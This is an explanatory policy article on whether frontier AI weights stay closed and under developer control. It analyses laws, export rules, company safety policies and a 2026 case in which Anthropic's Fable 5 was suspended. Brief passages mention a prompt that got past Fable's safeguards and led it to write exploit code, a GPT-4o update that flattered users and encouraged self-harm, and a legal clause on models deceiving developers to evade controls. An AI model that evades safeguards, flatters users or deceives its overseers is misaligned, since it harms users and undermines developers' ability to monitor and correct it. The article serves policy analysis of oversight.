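# The premise that frontier model weights stay closed and under developer control

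## What does it mean for a model's weights to be closed and under the developer's control?

A frontier AI model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest of any model at the time. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly keep them to themselves and sell access. Many AI laws, government directives and company safety policies depend on this arrangement. They place duties on a few identifiable developers in the expectation that only these developers hold the dangerous models and can monitor, change or switch them off. The premise is therefore that frontier weights stay closed, under the control of developers whom the law can reach.

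### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model converts text into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy, a fairly short program to do the arithmetic and enough computing power can run the model, and can also alter it through further training, known as fine-tuning.

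Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying their weights costs next to nothing, and running them costs something in between. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and the weights alone fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. (Storing each weight less precisely can cut that to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.) So not everyone who can download a model can run it at home. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that deliberate misuse of the largest downloadable models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill.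 But cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so using these models depends more on having money and skill than on owning chips.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users send requests to a service and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models that also come with their training data and code. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, the best-known downloadable families, are open-weight rather than open source by that definition.

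Closed models allow different degrees of access. Bengio and colleagues list models that people can use only through one application, models that programmers can call from their own software through an interface (an API), and models that customers can fine-tune through an API without holding the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable, since until then the developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. Releasing the weights under a restrictive licence doesn't preserve this control. Some open-weight licences forbid harmful uses, but much of this licensing is untested in court, as Lambert notes, and a contract restrains only people who intend to keep it or who can be found and sued.

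### Four claims inside the premise

"Closed and under control" runs together four claims:

- Exclusivity: only a few known developers hold models with the dangerous capability.
- Custody: those developers have neither published the weights nor lost them to theft or leaks.
- Power to intervene: the developer can monitor use, restrict access, correct the model or withdraw it after release.
- Accountability: the law that relies on the premise can reach whoever holds the weights.

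Exclusivity can fail even if no weights leak. Suppose three companies build models that can plan a serious cyberattack, and two years later fifteen more have trained their own because training has become cheaper. All eighteen keep their weights secure, monitor their services and answer to the courts. But a regulator that could follow three companies closely now has to follow eighteen, and may not know about some of them.

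Of the four, custody is the hardest to lose without losing the others. The clearest case is probably theft between rivals, where one of the three companies copies another's weights and runs them behind its own service. The same three companies still have the capability, each can still cut off its customers, and a court can reach the thief. Most losses of custody do more damage. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the developer's government can't fine it and the developer can't withdraw the copy. Publication goes furthest, because it gives the weights to an unknown number of people at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that after a download, the developer loses each of its levers "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes a model may well keep running a monitored service for it, but a customer suspended there for abuse can carry on with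 a downloaded copy.

A developer can also lose the power to intervene while the weights stay secret, and whether this had happened was partly at issue in a recent American lawsuit. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running in the Pentagon's classified networks, as Newsday (2026) reported. In the same filing, Anthropic said it has no visibility into those deployments and no "kill switch", according to Axios, *Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the developer could not have seen or stopped misuse, even though nobody had published or stolen the weights and everyone knew who the user was.

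Anthropic had a strong reason to say so, since the government's complaint was that it might interfere. In September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, though a judge in California had earlier found the Pentagon's parallel designation, under a different rule, unlawful. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". That view concerns what the Pentagon could reasonably fear about how Anthropic designs the model, and leaves open whether the company has any technical control over a copy that is already installed.

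Accountability fails most simply when a developer is outside the law's jurisdiction. A company in a country without a comparable law could build an equally capable model, keep it closed, log every request and sell only at home. The company would be known and have full control of its model, but the law that relies on the premise would not apply to it. Jurisdiction also complicates accountability for open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that these models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

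The distinction between the four claims matters because rules depend on them to different degrees. A duty to publish safety tests requires little more than accountability, whereas a developer can't fulfil a duty to cut off abusive users unless it has the power to intervene.

### How a regulator's picture goes out of date

Two bodies of work from outside AI help explain what happens when a premise like this one stops being true. One comes from systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems of machines, operators and managers. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, decides what to do based on a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the thing it controls. Feedback keeps the picture current. If the feedback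 is wrong, missing or late, the picture becomes inaccurate, and the controller can cause or allow an accident by doing what would have been right had the picture been true.

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and the procedure was to warm it with liquid ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, and everyone still believed this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. The two did react, gas built up, and the operators, who thought the restart was going too slowly, added heat. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and the reactor burst. She extends the analysis to the Dutch regulators, whose annual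 inspections mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

A rule about AI can go wrong if it assumes that capable models stay under their developers' control. Suppose a rule requires any company that offers the public a model able to plan attacks on power grids to verify its customers, record their requests and suspend abusive accounts within a day. When it takes effect, three companies have such models, and all three comply. Two years later, a fourth company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. It offers no service, so the rule doesn't apply to it, or to people who download the model and run it for themselves. The regulator still receives reports from the original three companies, and these now show less abuse because the people who used to lose their accounts have moved to downloaded copies. The reports are accurate and nobody has broken the rule, but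 the regulator wrongly believes that all such models sit behind monitored services.

The other body of work is assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American policy institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change those plans significantly if it were false. In the method's five steps, planners list the important assumptions; work out which could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers; choose signposts; choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true; and choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

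A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Clear signposts are hard to find. In one Army exercise that imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, the planners could not find any single event that would settle whether this was happening. Even several peacekeeping missions would prove little. Dewar and colleagues therefore want signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake, and they expect most assumptions to need more than one, since an assumption can fail in more than one way. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Defeat, a European request to leave or a change in American opinion could have ended that presence. Instead, the threat disappeared, which few planners would have picked as the most likely route.

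In a later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". When an organisation carries out a plan successfully, he writes, the assumptions that made it work become part of standard procedure, and eventually nobody thinks to question them. The invented rule seems to carry the same risk. Its load-bearing assumption, which the text doesn't mention, is that every model with the dangerous capability can be used only through somebody's service. If the drafters had written that down, they could easily have found a signpost to watch for, which is the day an open-weight model passes the same test that brings a company under the rule.

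Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, combined the two lines of work. She used RAND's vocabulary and defined a leading indicator as a warning that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. She dropped the attempt to estimate how likely an assumption is to fail and asked only whether it could plausibly fail during the life of the system. If it could, someone should monitor it. This approach suits the premise well, since nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that a company will decide to publish its weights. There is little evidence that such methods prevent disasters, though. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, and they base their case on planners having found it useful.

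### Release goes one way

Late feedback is an especially serious problem for the premise because the most important change, a developer publishing a closed model's weights, can happen at any time and, as Tse and colleagues note, can't be undone.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A few months later it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working.

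Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can partly reverse a release by taking the model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removing the model does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy.

This asymmetry does not show that publishing weights is a mistake. Tse and colleagues present it alongside many benefits of publication, including independent scrutiny, research that needs direct access to the weights, and private use on local machines, all of which are lost for as long as a model stays closed. But the asymmetry does affect when a regulator can act. A regulator who learns that a model is more dangerous than expected may still be able to have it withdrawn if it is closed, but not if its weights have already been published.

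### Two different things that might be closed

Most safety rules depend on models with a particular dangerous capability being closed. People who defend the premise often point out that the best models are closed, which is true as of December 2026 but is a different claim.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. Because chips and algorithms improve every year, a fixed budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. A fixed level of performance also requires a smaller budget, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

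Suppose a dangerous capability appears at some performance level *p*\*. The companies with the largest budgets reach it first, then move on to higher levels, and may stay ahead of everyone else indefinitely. Meanwhile the cost of reaching *p*\* keeps falling, so more developers can afford it. If any of them publishes the weights, others can get the dangerous capability without paying to train a model, even though the weights of frontier models are still closed.

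The model is much simplified. It treats computing power as the main determinant of performance and, in its basic form, gives every developer the same efficiency improvements. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies keep some of their algorithmic advances to themselves and have increased their spending faster than others, both of which widen their lead. A wider lead can delay when others reach *p*\*, but it doesn't stop the cost from falling. In the meantime, the leaders' better models may help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may have a large advantage.

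A rule aimed at whichever model is currently the most capable can keep working as long as the leading models stay closed. If a rule is aimed at a fixed capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, the premise holds only for a limited time after the first closed model acquires that capability.

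## Which AI rules depend on the premise?

Almost every law and policy on frontier AI depends on some part of the premise, but few state it. They treat open weights in three ways. Some never mention open weights and give every developer the same duties. Others exempt open-weight models, usually because the drafters believed that the most dangerous models were closed. The rest cover open-weight models but require something that a developer can do only if it keeps the weights closed. A single law can do all three in different clauses.

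### Which models the law covers

Most of these laws identify dangerous models by how much computation it took to train them. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026.

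A compute threshold works only if a dangerous capability takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and if regulators can hold those companies accountable. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe weakens the first condition, because cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold and better algorithms let a company reach the same capability without crossing it.

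European regulators can designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out. The Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the responsible official could raise its threshold but not lower it. The official would also have to take account of better algorithms, which is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold that can only rise suits a law meant to follow the few biggest developers, but not one meant to catch a fixed capability.

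The bill's requirements also increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Every developer over the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A company would need a published safety framework and an annual audit only if, over three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer that matched the leaders on a much smaller budget and then published its weights would therefore face the fewest requirements, although its model would be the hardest to control.

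Compute thresholds also exempt some people who modify open-weight models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes far less than that, so the person who does it has no duties under this part of the Act, and the company that does have them can't control the modified copy. The FRONTIER Act's July text is less clear. It counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's computing power, so a court might treat someone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model as having trained one.

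### State laws and stolen weights

Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

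These laws don't have separate rules for open-weight models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which includes publishing the weights. A company could write its framework, publish the required report and upload the weights on the same day without breaking the law. For the most part, then, SB 53 depends only on the state being able to hold developers accountable. Developers would still have to publish useful documents if every frontier model in California were open-weight, but the law could not make a developer in another country publish any.

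Two of its duties depend on more than that. A framework must describe how the company secures its "unreleased model weights", which assumes the company has custody of them. The word "unreleased" also means that the duty ends when the weights are published. Incident reporting depends on part of the power to intervene, because a developer can report only what it learns about, and it learns much less about copies running on other people's machines. The state laws partly make up for this by letting members of the public report incidents too.

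The treatment of theft is stranger. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The Future of Privacy Forum describes the laws of all three states as requiring actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. (SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.)

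If a company discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights, it knows it has lost control of them, but California law doesn't require it to report the theft to the state unless the stolen copy contributes to someone's death or injury. The company may never learn of such harm, because it can't see what the thief does with the copy. The theft might come to light sooner under US securities rules, which require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors.

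New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 counted the theft, escape or accidental release of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amendments that accompanied Governor Hochul's signature brought the Act much closer to California's law.

Federal drafters have since removed the harm condition, so the July U.S. House of Representatives text counts unauthorised access to weights as an incident even if it causes no harm. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident and gives companies five days to make a first report. Regulators need this kind of report more than almost any other to know whether the premise still holds, but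 no state law currently guarantees one.

### Rules that exempt open-weight models

In January 2025 the US government came close to writing the premise into law. A Biden administration export rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled technologies, as ECCN 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries. The rule did not cover published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that this left most open-source development uncontrolled. The Commerce Department said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones.

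The exemption also had a legal basis, since American export controls generally don't apply to published information. It meant, however, that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil but not to put them on a public website. The rule relied on companies having commercial reasons not to publish, which the leading ones did. It also relied on open models being worse, because requiring a licence for one model's weights achieves little if a foreign buyer can download another model that is just as good.

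In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Export controls on models returned in a different form in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two hosted models (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

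China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's report that month, the draft would control the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption reflects the fact that public technology can't be recalled. The licensing, however, applies while the developer still has sole custody and the government can refuse the export. How far the draft relies on the premise will therefore depend on how officials use that licence, especially as many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

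The American exemption that matters most in practice today is in the White House's vetting of new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed technology companies a framework for carrying it out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026) adds that developers would submit only closed American models whose benchmark results show "state-of-the-art" ability in cybersecurity and attack. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources because the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

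This exemption depends on exclusivity. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open-weight models did not yet match the top American ones. While that is true, the government loses little by reviewing only the strongest models. It also avoids burdening smaller developers during a race with China. But if an open-weight model caught up, the vetting would leave out the one kind of model that nobody can withdraw after a bad result. Xinhua reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. That would help if the review came before a new model's publication, but if the jump became apparent only when outsiders tested the published weights, the government could do little about it.

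Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk, because their ordinary use creates foreseeable dangers, as closed models' does. This seems right for duties before release, since any developer can test a model while it still has the only copy.

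The vetting has also become less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from an American advocacy group, describes the administration as regularly blocking frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. This makes the exemption for open-weight models more harmful, because if only closed models face real delays, a company with a borderline model has a reason to publish its weights.

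The AI Act has an exemption too, though it has little to do with the premise. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, because publishing the weights and architecture already gives outsiders much of that information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

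### Duties that only the holder of closed weights can carry out

American legislators first argued at length over whether a law can require developers to keep control that they lose by publishing a model's weights when they debated SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". That August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill, with its kill switch, would badly harm open-source development. By then the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

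The amendment made the duty possible to obey, because a company that had published its weights could comply by switching off its own servers. But every downloaded copy would have kept running in an emergency, so the clause would have been weakest for models with published weights, which were the hardest to contain.

Other parts of SB 1047 would probably have burdened open-weight developers more. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care over derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This duty would be harder to meet for developers who publish their weights, because they have to foresee what others will build instead of watching customers and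 stopping them. That is true even though reasonable care is a familiar legal standard and doesn't make a company answer for everything, as the bill's defenders could reply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was, in effect, to relying on exclusivity: he said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

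The AI Act is the main law in force that covers the most capable open-weight models and requires control over them. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider whose model has systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

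An open-weight provider can test a model before release as well as any other provider can. Its remaining duties are harder to meet after release. It can train safeguards into the weights, but it can't run filters around other people's copies. It learns of incidents only when somebody reports them to it, and it no longer has secret weights to protect. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A closed-model provider can do that within hours, but an open-weight provider can only take down its own page and ask the hosting sites to do the same.

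The legislators acknowledge in an explanatory passage of the Act that compliance measures may be harder to implement once a developer has released a model as open source, and they give this as a reason for developers to notify the Commission early. Early notice helps only if the Commission acts before the weights are public.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does better on one point because it states the assumption behind its security commitment and what happens when that assumption fails. The commitment ends if the model is inferior in capability to at least one model whose weights anyone can download, or if the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. The first condition is sound, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free alternative. But it treats capability as a single ranking, and a closed model could trail the best open-weight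 model at most tasks and still be ahead in virology.

### The bills before Congress

CSIS found that the newer state bills it examined had all dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, House members revived the idea with a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government itself to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

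The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes how the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. This could work quickly for a closed model. But the order applies to the developer, and someone who has downloaded the weights is normally not the developer. If the danger came from a published model, the order could stop the company from releasing the next version, but it would not stop other people from using the copies they already had.

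The July text does at least treat releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and a public report. The duty therefore applies at the last point where it can make a difference, although the developer would make the assessment itself and could still release the weights afterwards.

The July text's definition of catastrophic risk could also cause trouble if the premise failed. One form of that risk is a model giving help with a weapon when that help is "not publicly available". If a downloadable model gave the same help, the developer of a closed model could argue that the help was public and that its own model therefore fell outside the definition. A separate exclusion suggests the opposite, because it exempts information available elsewhere only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. A court would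 have to reconcile the two provisions.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and by early December it had two competitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release.

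That comparison doesn't mention open weights, and neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Judging by these descriptions, both new bills belong with the rules that don't address open weights. This omission matters less for approval before release than for most other duties, because a developer who is about to publish a model still holds the only copy, and the government can treat it like a model about to be offered as a service. Approval mainly requires that the developer be accountable. An American open-weight developer would have to wait for permission, but a developer in China could publish without it, and Americans could download the model.

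The SAFE AI Act's other tools depend more on developers keeping control of their weights. Jacobs' office describes an emergency authority to "stop dangerous models", but the government can stop a model only if it can reach whoever is running it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a stranger fine-tunes a published model and the altered copy breaks into a hospital's network, someone will have to decide whether it is still the original developer's model. Holding the developer liable might deter companies from publishing models at all, but otherwise the hospital would have to sue a person it may never identify.

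The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, explicitly counts open-source release as a form of deployment. The bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### What companies have promised

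Companies' own policies depend more openly than most laws do on developers keeping control of the weights. Signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 pledged to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Individual companies' policies then tied the level of protection to the model's capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under a security standard meant to stop most attackers, though not the most capable states, from stealing the weights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, promised in its February 2025 framework to withhold any model that reached its "high" risk threshold until the company had reduced the risk.

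Some of these policies also explicitly rely on exclusivity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as a public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind warns that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. These clauses are reasonable for a company that doesn't want to take on burdens for no benefit. But unless companies apply them narrowly, one careless release could weaken protection at several companies at once, even for capabilities that the released model doesn't have.

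California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises strong protection for its weights and fails to provide it can face a civil penalty. But the law lets each company decide how much protection to promise.

### The rules side by side

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Clause | Part of the premise it relies on | Consequence if that part is false |
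| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Exclusivity, accountability | Dangerous models trained with less escape the duties unless the Commission designates them |
| EU AI Act, in force | Provider must secure a systemic-risk model; Commission may ask it to withdraw or recall the model | Custody, power to intervene | The provider can take down its own page, but downloaded copies keep running |
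| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Company secures weights unless a better model is downloadable | Custody, exclusivity | The duty lapses by design |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Power to intervene | Only the copies that the developer controls would have stopped |
| SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, due in January 2027; Illinois SB 315, enacted | Large developers publish safety frameworks | Accountability | Developers beyond the states' reach publish nothing |
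| The same three state laws | Developers report a theft of weights only if harm follows | Custody | The state may learn of a theft late or never |
| US export rule on weights (ECCN 4E091), unenforced since May 2025 | Licence for closed weights above 10²⁶ operations; published weights exempt | Exclusivity, custody | Foreign buyers can download an equivalent model without a licence |
| China's export controls, draft | Licences for restricted models deployed abroad; public technology exempt | Custody | The controls cannot reach anything that developers have already published |
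| White House vetting framework, August 2026, nominally voluntary | Government tests leading closed models; open-weight models exempt | Exclusivity | The government does not test an equally capable open-weight model before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, since revised | Commerce Secretary may suspend a developer's use or deployment of a model | Power to intervene, accountability | The order binds the developer but not people who hold copies |
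| MONITOR Act, bill | Approval before release | Accountability | Foreign developers publish without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Emergency power to stop models; developer liability | Power to intervene, accountability | Copies keep running, and victims may find nobody to sue |
| Company safety policies | Security for weights rises with capability | Custody, in some cases exclusivity | Some companies may relax protection after a rival's unsafe release |

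## What can be done about a closed model that cannot be done about a published one?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, and within hours no customer could use them. Anthropic could comply because it had kept the weights. Over the next three weeks it used most of the powers a developer has over a closed model, and its customers learned that this control can harm them.

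### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and it passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that look for and fix software flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through this programme, Project Glasswing.

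At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with an order that took effect immediately. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

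The letter gave no details of the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified some software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the model or pull it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another reported worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

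Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could also find them. The company argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

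Anthropic's later tests supported the point about other models because several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a stake in the conclusion, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and also thought they showed defensive work.

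On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the terms from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work out protocols with the government for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

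### What would be left after publication

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Amazon's researchers could have found the same bypass and the government could have been just as alarmed, but Anthropic would have had far fewer ways to respond.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it could not have seen most use of the model. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass. Once a model is published, other companies that host it for paying customers can also keep logs and run filters if they choose, but nobody else sees what users do on machines they control.

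Account bans and rate limits also depend on the developer standing between the user and the model. The developer can suspend an abusive customer. It can also cap requests, which slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a way around the safeguards or thousands of answers to train a copy. Someone who holds the weights is limited only by the computing power they can afford. If a company hosting a published model bans a customer, the customer can switch to another host or rent chips to run the model themselves.

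Anthropic's ability to correct a released model mattered most in ending the dispute. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When Fable came back, every user got the new classifier and nobody could keep the old one. If a model's weights were published, responsible hosts would probably install such an update, but the people it is meant to stop could leave it out.

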